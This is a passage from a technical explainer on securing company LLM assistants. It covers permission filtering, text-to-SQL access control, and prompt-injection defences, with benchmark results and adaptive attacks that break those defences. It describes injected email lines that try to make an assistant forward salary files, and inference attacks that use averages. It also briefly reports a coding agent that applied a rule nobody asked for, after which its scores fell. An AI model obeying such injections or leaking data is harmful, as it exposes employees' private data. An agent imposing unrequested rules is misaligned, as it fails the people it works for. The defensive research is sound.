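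Separate indexes make the most sense when a software vendor serves several customers. Customers rarely share documents, so the vendor stores few duplicates. If a developer forgets a permission filter, a company's files are exposed to its own staff rather than to a competitor's. The harness must choose the index based on the authenticated login, and cached answers must also be separated by customer.

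All of these designs can keep salaries away from Ben if the filter runs before any model reads the passages, including a smaller model that only ranks search results. Systems that retrieve by following links between records need more checks, because a project file that Ben is allowed to read can link to a colleague's entry, which links to a salary. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that checks authorisation at every link, and notes that access and privacy controls commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality.

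### Checking the model's query

The second place for a check is between the model and the database. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, give the formal rule. Let $T_u$ be the set of tables that user $u$ may read, and $C_u(t)$ the set of columns that $u$ may read in table $t$. A query $y$ complies if

$$tab(y) \subseteq T_u \quad \text{and} \quad col(y,t) \subseteq C_u(t) \ \text{ for every } t \in tab(y)$$

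where $tab(y)$ is the set of tables the query uses and $col(y,t)$ is the set of columns it uses from table $t$. In other words, every table and column must be in the user's permitted set. A column counts even if it never appears in the answer. A query for the names of everyone earning over £50,000 displays no salaries, but it uses the salary column to choose the names, so Ben can't run it.

Ben's request for an average also uses the salary column, so the harness rejects the query before the database runs it. The harness can then return the reason or prompt the model for a different query. But it has to interpret SQL exactly as the database does, because a mismatch could let a forbidden query through. The database's own permissions should therefore stay enabled as a second check.

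The company might let Ben see the average salary but not individual salaries. A rule about which columns a query mentions can't express that. Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL*, label each column as public, hidden, usable only in conditions, or usable only in aggregates such as averages. If salary has the last label, Ben can get the average but not a list. Their system, PCC-SQL, applies the labels while the model writes the query. Wherever a column name could come next, it gives forbidden columns a probability of zero, and it refuses if no permitted column is available.

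PCC-SQL leaked nothing with three open-weight models on three benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, violated the policy on 20.4% of questions on one benchmark and 17.8% on another when given the policy only in its prompt. When code detected violations and gave Opus up to three more attempts, those rates fell to 0.5% and 5.0%. A harness could block the remaining violations by refusing whenever the last attempt still failed, so PCC-SQL's bigger benefit is finding permitted alternatives. On the first benchmark, it produced a compliant, working query for 88.7% of questions with a small Qwen model, compared with 68.4% for Opus with retries.

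A query that complies with the permissions can still fail to answer the user's question. With the largest model Miyamoto and colleagues tested, PCC-SQL returned the correct result for 48.2% of permitted questions on one benchmark and 18.2% on another. The guarantee covers only basic SQL. The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities during generation, so they could not apply it to Claude.

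In Ben's case, the labels also don't prevent a query that averages salaries over a single name, which would return that person's salary. Miyamoto and colleagues treat privacy guarantees for groups as a separate problem. A company that allows averages should also set a minimum group size.

### Relying on the model to refuse

The third option is to put Ben's permissions in the prompt. To test this, Klisura and colleagues added permissions to two collections of database questions: Spider, which covers many subjects, and BIRD, which has larger and messier databases. The result was about 19,600 role-specific questions from Spider and 35,800 from BIRD. Each database had four roles:

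- **Role 1** could read everything.
- **Role 2** could read only some tables.
- **Role 3** could read some columns in every table.
- **Role 4** could read a few non-sensitive tables and aggregated attributes.

In the first setup, one model received the policy and the question, then either refused or wrote the query. In the second, one model wrote the query, then a verifier, run as a separate model call, checked it against the policy.

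Klisura and colleagues scored refusals with F1, which combines precision ($P$), the share of the model's refusals that were correct, and recall ($R$), the share of forbidden requests that the model refused.

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 combines precision and recall into a score with a maximum of 1, and a low value for either pulls it down. With no worked examples in the prompt, the verifier raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 from 0.797 to 0.877 on Spider and from 0.701 to 0.852 on BIRD. Recall, the share of forbidden requests the model caught, matters more for security. On Spider it rose from 0.708 to 0.862, so the share the model missed fell from about 29% to 14%.

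In one of their examples, which is almost exactly Ben's case, a user who could see the names of employees and departments, but not salaries, asked for average salaries. The single model wrote the query anyway, while the verifier detected the salary column and refused the request.

Letting through 14% of forbidden requests is far too much for payroll, and performance was worse with long policies. In the two-step setup on BIRD, reported leakage rose from 5.5% with short policies to 33.0% with long ones, which averaged about 22,700 characters. The 33.0% figure may be inaccurate, because the same results list a recall of 0.974 for the long policies, which is hard to reconcile with that much leakage. But F1 also fell, from 0.904 to 0.690.

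A language model is also a strange choice for the verifier. Klisura and colleagues used ordinary code to determine which requests each role could make, then measured how closely a language model matched the code. A company with a machine-readable policy can run the code instead. A model is more useful for working out whether another, permitted query would answer the question.

The models in that study were small: GPT-4o-mini and three open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In July 2026, Fei and colleagues tested stronger models on Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench, a harder benchmark that includes requests to change data. The table shows the share of all requests for which each model wrote a query when it should have refused, or wrote one that broke the policy.

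| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.0% | 29.7% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, coder version | 33.6% | 49.9% | 45.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |

Stronger models are clearly better at this, and reasoning before answering seems to help a lot. The best of these models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. But these were ordinary questions, and nobody was trying to trick the models.

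Fei and colleagues also tried hiding the forbidden columns from the model. This reduced the most dangerous errors, queries that would have returned the correct but forbidden answer. With DeepSeek's coder version, these fell from 329 to 54 out of 1,534 on BIRD. For GPT-5-mini, however, the overall violation rate rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. The model often used permitted columns to answer a different question. For example, it might answer a question about salaries with the average project budget. It also guessed the names of forbidden columns 144 times, up from 69. The database still has to refuse queries for forbidden columns, because a model can easily guess a name like "salary".

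OrgAccess, a benchmark that Klisura and colleagues also used, goes beyond databases. It covers 40 kinds of workplace permission, such as spending limits and regional restrictions, and asks a model whether to grant a request fully, grant it partly or reject it. GPT-4.1's F1 scores for the three answers ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 when a request involved one permission, and from 0.25 to 0.27 when it involved five. The five-permission scores are below the 0.33 or so that random guessing would score if the three answers were equally common, so flaws in the benchmark's machine-written answers may explain part of the drop. A verifier also helped on OrgAccess, but scores stayed low: in Klisura and colleagues' tests, it raised GPT-4o-mini's average F1 from 0.288 to 0.379 on the easiest questions and from 0.195 to 0.253 on the hardest.

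### Training permissions into the model

A company can also train a model on examples of who may ask for what. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) did this for two imaginary companies with 20 roles each. They trained both LLMs and small text classifiers to grant or deny requests, and also trained LLMs to answer or refuse directly.

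On a dataset adapted from existing instructions, the most accurate classifier was right 90.0% of the time but still granted 18.9% of the requests it should have denied. The LLMs that answered directly were right 73.0% to 79.7% of the time and granted 24% to 34% of the requests they should have denied. These models also get the user's role from a line of text placed before the request, which is easy to imitate unless the harness controls it.

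Training doesn't transfer well to unfamiliar databases either. After Klisura and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on Spider, its F1 was 0.933 on Spider but 0.663 on BIRD. Fei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Spider, which cut its violation rate there from about 50% to 6%, but the model then wrongly refused 20% of all requests. Training also goes out of date whenever the company changes its policy.

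Permissioned models are a sounder approach. Klisura and colleagues describe two such systems, PermLLM and AdapterSwap, which train separate adapters (small sets of extra model weights) for different groups of data. The harness can load only the adapters that Ben's credentials cover, so code makes the access decision. If the base model never trained on payroll data, Ben's version can't reveal salaries, because it never learned them. This helps companies that insist on training models on confidential data, since row-level rules can't filter a model's weights. But the data must divide clearly into groups, and the company has to maintain many adapters.

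### What the model can add

Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, in *ACCESS DENIED INC*, argue that filtering by clearance level alone can cause performance and privacy problems, and that models should learn to recognise sensitive information themselves. They have a point, because permissions usually apply to files, tables and columns, but an answer can be sensitive even when its source is permitted. Suppose Ben may read a project budget that lists the total labour cost of his two-person team. He can subtract his own pay to work out his colleague's. A model might recognise that this answer is sensitive, which a file filter cannot do.

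A model has to read a secret to decide whether to withhold it, and after that a prompt injection, a persistent user or an ordinary mistake can release it. If the secret never enters the prompt, none of these can make the model reveal it. The model can still be a useful extra check after the permission filter, but only if it can withhold data the filter allowed and can never release data the filter blocked.

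### What correct filtering misses

The first remaining problem is stale permissions. A search index usually keeps its own copy of each document's access list. If Ben leaves a project on Monday and the index updates on Friday, he can search the project's files until then. Revocation can also be slow. Han and colleagues note that removing a role's vectors from a single large index can break the links that search depends on and force a full rebuild, while an index divided by role can limit the change to that role's part. A harness can catch most stale permissions by rechecking the few passages it retrieves against the live permissions in the original system. This adds some delay, and memories saved while Ben still had access need a similar check.

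Documents shared too widely are a harder problem, because the filter is working as designed when it lets them through. If somebody saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder open to the whole company, Ben has permission to read it. He might never have found it by browsing, but with the assistant he only has to ask about salaries. The company has to correct the sharing settings, ideally before it connects the assistant. Until the settings are fixed, it can leave risky folders out of the index. A model can help by flagging widely shared files that look confidential, so that a person can review them.

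The last problem is that permitted facts can together reveal a restricted one. This is the question NIST left open about answers assembled from several sources. Fei and colleagues give the example of a user who can't see salaries but can see hourly wages and hours worked. Averages can leak information too. Suppose Ben learns that a team of four earned an average of £4,000 each in March, and that the average was £4,200 in April after a fifth person joined. The total rose from £16,000 to £21,000, so if nobody else's pay changed, the new colleague earns £5,000. A minimum group size of four would allow both queries. *SAFENLIDB* (2025) lists this kind of inference among its attacks on database assistants, along with hiding the revealing queries among harmless ones.

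A defence would have to account for what Ben has already learned. *Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (2017) describes a system that tracks what each user could believe about the data, with permissions that limit how confident the user may become about a secret. Such a system could refuse Ben's second average even though it allowed the first.

This requires modeling what Ben already knows, which is already difficult with one database. An assistant that also searches email and project files gives him many more ways to learn when a colleague joined, and he can ask a co-worker to run the second query. A simpler option is to give Ben only a company-wide average once a year. By then, enough people have joined, left or changed pay that subtracting one year's total from the next is unlikely to reveal anyone's salary.

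## Marking instructions and data inside the prompt

Permission checks can't catch a request for every employee's salary that an attacker plants in the pension provider's email, because only the source of the request is wrong. The harness has a record of the source because it assembled the prompt, but getting the model to act on that record is the hard part.

Methods for doing this range from a pair of tags around the email to changes in how the model represents each token.

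### Delimiters, roles and spotlighting

The simplest method is to put delimiters around the email, such as an opening tag that reads "external email" and a matching closing tag, and to instruct the model in the system prompt to treat anything between the tags as information only. David C writes that even this can help. Message roles work in much the same way, but use the chat template's own markers. The harness puts the email in a tool message instead of pasting it into Ana's message. In both cases, the harness must first delete any text in the email that looks like a marker.

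Roles also have an order, and ordinary code can enforce part of it. Alam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity*, rank the parts of a prompt as

$$S > D > U > R$$

where $S$ is the system prompt, $D$ the developer's instructions, $U$ the user's message and $R$ retrieved text. Before the model reads anything, a gateway searches the user's message and the retrieved text for fixed patterns. It strips out text that imitates a higher role and blocks requests that try to override one. In one test case, a user asks about company policies and a retrieved document contains a fake system message, which the gateway catches.

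The gateway caught all 100 attacks in the team's test set, raised no false alarms on 50 harmless requests and added 0.04 milliseconds of delay. But the team wrote both the patterns and the attacks, so the perfect score probably reflects the test set more than the defence. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

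Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2024, can mark the email throughout its text. In a version called datamarking, the harness replaces every space in the email with an unusual character, so that "March payroll total" becomes "March^payroll^total". The system prompt tells the model never to follow instructions written that way. Another version encodes the email, for instance in Base64, and the model decodes it while reading. Encoding makes the email very easy to distinguish from the rest of the prompt, but weaker models make mistakes when they decode it. In every version, the model still receives one stream of tokens and a request to treat some of them differently.

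### Training a model to rank its sources

An instruction hierarchy trains the ranking of sources into the model's weights and leaves the prompt unchanged. OpenAI researchers described the method in 2024. They trained a model on conversations in which lower-ranked instructions sometimes agree with higher-ranked ones and sometimes contradict them. When the two conflict, the correct response in the training data is the one the model would have given without the lower-ranked instruction. If Ana asks for a summary of the provider's email and the email contains a demand for salaries, the correct response is just a summary.

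StruQ (Chen and colleagues, 2024) changes both the prompt format and the model's training. The harness puts Ana's request in an instruction channel and the email in a data channel. It separates the two with reserved markers and deletes any copies of those markers from the email. The model is trained on examples in which the data channel contains a stray instruction and the correct answer ignores it. Alam and colleagues point out that this requires retraining and a different interface, so a company that rents a closed model can't add it.

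SecAlign, a later method from some of the same researchers, also shows the model what a wrong answer looks like. For each prompt $x$ with an injected instruction, the training data contains a good reply $y_w$ that answers the user and a bad reply $y_l$ that obeys the injection. Training minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

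Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a reply, $\pi_{ref}$ is the probability under the original model, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the bad reply to the good one. In Ana's case, $y_w$ is the summary and $y_l$ is a reply that starts listing salaries. Meta SecAlign (2025) is an open-weight model trained this way.

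### Changing how tokens are represented

A model's first step is to convert each token into a vector, called an embedding. In an ordinary model, the word "send" gets the same embedding whether Ana wrote it or a stranger did. Instructional segment embeddings add a second vector that depends on the source:

$$h_i = E(x_i) + S(s_i)$$

$E(x_i)$ is the usual embedding of token $x_i$, and $S(s_i)$ is a learned vector for its source $s_i$, such as the system prompt, the user or outside data. "Send" in Ana's message and "send" in the email now enter the model as different vectors.

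ASIDE (2025) leaves instruction tokens alone and rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees:

$$h_i = R\,E(x_i)$$

The rotation $R$ makes the two versions of "send" perpendicular. Because $R$ is fixed, it adds no trainable parameters, but the model still needs training to use the difference.

Both methods improve on tags because an attacker who controls every word of the email still can't change the source the harness assigns. Ye and colleagues' probes showed that writing style can outweigh a role's markers, and a signal attached to every token should be harder to outweigh. But later layers mix the signal with everything else in the prompt, and how much weight it gets depends on training.

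Gupta (2025), in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, claims to remove that dependence. The system gives each token a signed trust level and modifies attention, the step in which the computation at one token draws on other tokens, by setting the attention weight to zero for forbidden pairs. None of 346 fixed attack prompts succeeded, and response time roughly doubled, from 4.4 to 9.2 seconds. Gupta also offers a proof that low-trust text cannot influence the computation at higher-trust tokens.

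The proof doesn't establish what the company would need, because Gupta's mask prevents low-trust tokens from reading high-trust ones, not the reverse. Reversing the mask would fix the proof but still wouldn't protect the reply. Generated tokens take the lowest trust level of anything before them, so once the email is in the prompt, the reply counts as low-trust text and is allowed to read the injected request. The proof would then cover the system prompt and Ana's message, but the email couldn't affect those anyway, because they come before it and each token in these models can read only earlier tokens.

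### Classifiers that screen incoming text

A company can also put a second model, a classifier, in front of the first. The classifier reads the email and estimates the probability that it contains an injection. If the probability is above a threshold, say 0.9, the harness quarantines the email. This method is easy to add and works with any model, including a closed one.

The classifier often lacks the information it needs, though. Siu and colleagues give the example of a request to delete a certain file, which is an attack if it comes from a stranger's document but legitimate if it comes from the user. A classifier given only the sentence has to get one of those cases wrong. The text it receives may also differ from what the main model receives.

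Attacks are also rare, so even an accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the company receives 10,000 emails a day and 10 contain an injection. A classifier that catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of other mail will raise 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Somebody has to review them all, and people who approve agents' actions already approve most of them with little scrutiny. Lowering the threshold to catch the tenth attack would raise more false alarms.

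### Results under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' own attempts to get around a model's rules). Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks, designed with each defence in mind, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

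| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |

StruQ failed in every case tested. Of four injection classifiers, three let through more than 90% of attacks and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

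The attackers in these tests had plenty of computing power, and against the classifiers they could see the score for each attempt. A stranger emailing Ana could not see those scores. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had earlier reached a similar result in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassing all eight defences they tested with success rates above 50%. The 12 defences Nasr and colleagues tested did not include segment embeddings or ASIDE.

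A low success rate against a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. Training on such a list is also a weak defence. Nasr and colleagues note that image classifiers became meaningfully more robust only when researchers generated new attacks during training.

OpenAI has since moved in that direction with GPT-Red, which it described in July 2026 as a model it trains to find injection weaknesses so that it can harden its other models against them. On a set of indirect injection scenarios, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, while human testers succeeded in 13%. In Nasr and colleagues' study, by contrast, people collectively broke every scenario in a selected subset, while an automated attack broke 69%. A developer that relies only on human testers may now be missing most of its model's weaknesses.

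### One attempt and many

Developers now publish prompt injection test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The results depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for that Anthropic model, released in late 2025, and VentureBeat gives them for its successor, released in February 2026.

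| Model and setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |

If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

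For Opus 4.5, this gives 38% after 10 attempts, close to the measured figure, but 99% after 100, when the measured figure was 63%. So attempts aren't independent. Some targets fail after a few attempts and others withstand many, so a company can't calculate its long-run risk from a single-attempt score. It needs the success rate over repeated attempts in a setting like its own, since the gap between coding and screen control shows how much the setting matters.

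Safeguards outside the model can matter even more. For Opus 4.6 on the screen-control test, they cut the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. For a browser agent running on Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, they cut the rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to a later VentureBeat comparison. For Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had not put on sale, the rate was 5.9% without them. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an outside benchmark for indirect injection.

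OpenAI's scores are higher, but at least some of them come from an easier test. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 resisted 96.3% of known attacks arriving through connected services, down from 99.8% for its predecessor. The failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, so by this measure a company that upgraded would have become easier to attack. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for an earlier model. The indirect score matters for Ana's inbox, and at GPT-6 Sol's rate about one attack in 35 still works.

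### Whether training could create a boundary

Models have improved enough to raise the question of whether better training could make marking a true security boundary. Willison (2026) discusses an email assistant on Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attacks with little more than a list of forbidden actions in its prompt. If the attacks were a random sample, the success rate would be below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. But attackers don't choose their attacks at random, and the next one may try something that none of the 6,000 did. Willison thinks the labs' training works but still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

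David C's comparison with parameterised queries suggests it could not. Marking, training and detection are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the model lacks.

Segment embeddings and ASIDE partly answer this by giving the model separate representations of instructions and data, but they don't give it separate rules for processing them. The model learns how to treat data tokens from a finite number of examples, and nobody can check its behaviour on every possible email. By contrast, a developer can test a parameterised query's mechanism once and rely on it for all inputs.

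A database can store a name without acting on its meaning, but the assistant is only useful if the email affects what it does. It has to use the figures the provider sends, answer the provider's questions and sometimes follow the provider's checklist. An attacker can therefore send a false figure or a plausible request that even a perfectly trained model would have good reason to act on. This seems the strongest reason to doubt that training alone will ever be enough.

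The remaining risk could be small, and companies often accept small risks. If a future model obeyed one injection in ten million, marking would be enough for an assistant that summarises newsletters. Relying on marking alone would be harder to justify for payroll, where one failure can expose everyone's salary. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use of an LLM.

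The same article suggests watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack. This fits the system-card results. If the harness suspends outside email after a few blocked calls, an attacker's success rate could stay closer to the one-attempt rate than to the 200-attempt rate. The company should still assume that marking will sometimes fail, and limit what the model can do in the call that reads the email.

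### Rules that exist only as text

Marking tells the model which instructions have authority, but it doesn't enforce them. The same is true of the written rules that coding agents load from a project file. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and found 870 security rules. About 84 to 96% of such rules had no matching built-in control, depending on how closely a control had to fit the rule. Yan's main estimate uses the stricter standard.

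Claude Code can block an exact command, so it can enforce an instruction that says "Do not run" followed by that command. It can't enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because none of its built-in controls can search a commit for secrets. Both instructions are ordinary sentences in the same file, and the developer gets no indication of which one the software will enforce.

Teams may still enforce some of these 84 to 96% of rules with their own scripts or with checks that run before code is merged, which Yan didn't measure. A matching control may also exist but not be switched on. The search method also found only about two-thirds of the security rules in a sample of files, so the figures may not hold for the rules it missed.

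Written rules can change what an agent does. Yan cites a result in which removing one sentence about an agent's permitted scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%. But the effects are hard to predict. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents the same 278-word rules file. Three performed about as well as before. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex CLI, followed a general rule about preventing duplicate requests even though the task hadn't asked for it, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

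Dhuri also put a gate, a filter made of ordinary code, between three of the agents and a mock service. The agents made forbidden requests in 5 of 90 gated runs, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it, and the gate blocked them all. Those numbers are too small to show whether the file helped. A scripting error also left the gate on for every relevant run with the rules file, so the study didn't test the file alone. With the gate off and an unrelated file in place, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs.

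Yan suggests that agent software should show next to each rule whether a control enforces it. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness record this whenever it loads a rules file. Ana's rule about emailing outsiders would have a blank entry in such a record until an engineer wrote the recipient check.

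## Isolating untrusted text from tools and secrets

If marking fails and a model obeys a stranger's instruction, the harm depends on what the model can do. An attacker gains very little if the model can only return the name of a month, but may learn every salary in the company if it can open Ana's files and send email.

Context isolation means keeping untrusted text out of any model call that can use tools or read secrets. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) require that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can guarantee this with current kinds of language model, so all of their designs give up some flexibility.

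### Three capabilities to keep apart

A common rule of thumb is that an agent should not combine untrusted input, private data and a way to send data out. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Ana's assistant has all three, since it can read outside email, query payroll and send messages.

Removing any one of them prevents an injection from stealing data. A company can apply the rule by reading a list of the assistant's tools, before running any tests. It is harder to spot every way data can leave. For example, a web search sends its query to another company's server, and a reply to Ana can contain a link with a salary in its URL.

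The rule covers only theft. If an agent can delete files, untrusted input alone is enough for it to do damage. The rule is also hard to apply to a whole assistant, because answering the pension provider requires all three capabilities. Isolation designs avoid this problem by dividing the capabilities among separate model calls, with ordinary code controlling what passes between them.

### Planning before reading

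Suppose Ana asks the assistant to check which month's payroll total the pension provider wants and send it to them. The provider's latest email asks for March, but an attacker has added a line to the email telling the assistant to forward Ana's salary file to another address. An ordinary agent reads that line in the same context it uses to open files and send mail.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes its list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside. Here, the model would plan to read the email, fetch the total and send it to the provider's address in the company's contacts. The harness allows only those calls, so an instruction in the email can't add a step that opens the salary file.

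The email can still influence what goes into each call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that sends the day's calendar to the user's boss. An injection in a calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can rewrite the message.

The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, closes more of this gap. A privileged model receives Ana's request and can call tools, but it never receives the email. A quarantined model reads the email and has no tools. Ordinary code stores the email in a variable, and the privileged model can pass along the variable's name without access to its contents.

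For Ana's job, the privileged model has the quarantined model identify which month the email asks about, and the code accepts only the name of a month as an answer. Even if the quarantined model follows the injected line, it can't forward a file. The worst it can do is name the wrong month.

If the code accepted free text and showed it to the privileged model, the quarantined model could repeat the injection. Free text is safer when it stays in a variable, where the assistant can use it to send Ana a summary of the email without the privileged model reading it.

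A variant called map-reduce gives each document to its own isolated model. If the task is to collect this month's invoices, for example, each model reads one file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly listed as an invoice, but it can't affect the answer for any other file.

### CaMeL: the plan as a program

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the privileged model write its plan as a program. For Ana's request, the program might look like this:

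```
email = read_latest_email(sender=provider)
month = quarantined_model("Which month?", email, answer=MONTH)
total = payroll_total(month)
send_email(to=provider_address, body=total)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The label on `month` shows that the value came from the email, and the label on `total` shows that the value depends on both `month` and the payroll system. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they are records attached to data, not Hardy's unforgeable references.

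Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policy. A policy might forbid sending anything derived from private data to a person who is not allowed to read that data. The check matters because a fixed program can still pass the wrong data to a tool. For example, if the quarantined model could return free text, it might put a secret from one document into a message that Ana had asked the assistant to send.

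*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the program's main guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that outside text can't add a tool call that the program doesn't contain. The text can still determine which existing branch runs. If Ana's program replied to routine questions and deleted messages marked as spam, an attacker could cause a deletion by making a genuine message look like spam.

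### FIDES and the label rule

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, makes more use of the labels and lets the model plan as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label says whether the data is trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the system derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the new label is

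$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ is called a join. It gives the combined data the lowest integrity and the highest confidentiality of its sources. So $z$ is trusted only if $x$ and $y$ both are, and its permitted readers are the people who may read both:

$$R_z = R_x \cap R_y$$

If only Ana and the finance director may read a payroll file, and only Ana and Ben may read a project plan, then only Ana may read a summary of both. A model's output inherits the access restrictions on everything in its context (the "join" of those restrictions), because there is no reliable way to tell which parts influenced it.

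FIDES can then run two deterministic checks before a tool call:

- **Integrity:** a call with real consequences must come from a trusted context and have trusted arguments.
- **Confidentiality:** every recipient must be a permitted reader of the data being sent.

When a tool returns something that would make the planner's context untrusted, FIDES puts it in a variable. The planner can ask a quarantined model about the variable or open it, but opening it makes the context untrusted too. Ana's job would run as follows:

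1. The planner reads Ana's request, which is trusted, and calls for the provider's latest email. The harness stores the body in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The quarantined model reads the email, including the line about the salary file. It can return only a month.
3. The harness labels the answer as untrusted but also records that it has just twelve possible values. The company's policy accepts such a narrow answer, so the planner can read "March" and carry on.
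4. The planner fetches March's total and asks to send it to the provider.

A choice among the twelve months carries at most $\log_2 12 \approx 3.6$ bits of information, too little to hold an instruction to steal a file.

Suppose the planner opens the whole email, follows its instructions, and tries to send the salary file to the attacker. Two checks would each block this without having to recognise the email as an attack. The integrity check blocks it because the planner's context is now untrusted, and the confidentiality check because the attacker is not a permitted reader of the file.

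A strict confidentiality check also blocks what Ana asked for in step 4, because the provider isn't on the list of people who may read payroll totals. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies such labels to an agent's command shell, describes a looser rule that allows a call if it passes either of the two checks. The total can then go to an outsider as long as no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. The salary file still can't go to the attacker, because that send fails both checks. But the looser rule relies on the planner to understand Ana correctly, and the planner may misunderstand her even when there is no attack.

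### When labels spread

Combining data can only make its labels more restrictive. If an ordinary agent reads one outside email, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted, and it cannot take any important action for the rest of the task. Reader lists shrink in the same way. After the assistant combines files from payroll, legal and three projects, Ana may be the only person allowed to see the result. Summaries of long histories can also spread labels.

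Costa and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They compared an agent with no defence, the same agent with label checks, and FIDES, which uses the checks and also hides untrusted data in variables. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Tasks | No defence | Label checks only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
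| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Injections succeeded 152 times against the undefended agent and never against the other two. With its checks turned off, FIDES let through 21, because the planner could open a variable and follow instructions it found there. So the checks provide the security guarantee, and the variables mainly allow the agent to complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise block.

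With GPT-4o, FIDES completed only about 8 percentage points more tasks than label checks alone, and still about 34 points fewer than with no defence. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over label checks alone grew to 16 points. GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model, so at least part of the loss in completed tasks should shrink as models improve.

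The perfect security score was also partly due to the labels. AgentDojo has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. It can mark everything from outside as untrusted, but its system will then probably complete fewer tasks.

One way to slow the spread of labels is to estimate which earlier text influenced a tool call and combine only the labels on that text. Shah and Kathrotia cite RTBAS, a system that uses models to make this estimate and stopped every targeted attack in the AgentDojo benchmark with a small loss of usefulness. But they warn that a model that assigns labels has to read untrusted text, so an attacker can target it. Labels assigned this way are no longer deterministic facts about where the data came from.

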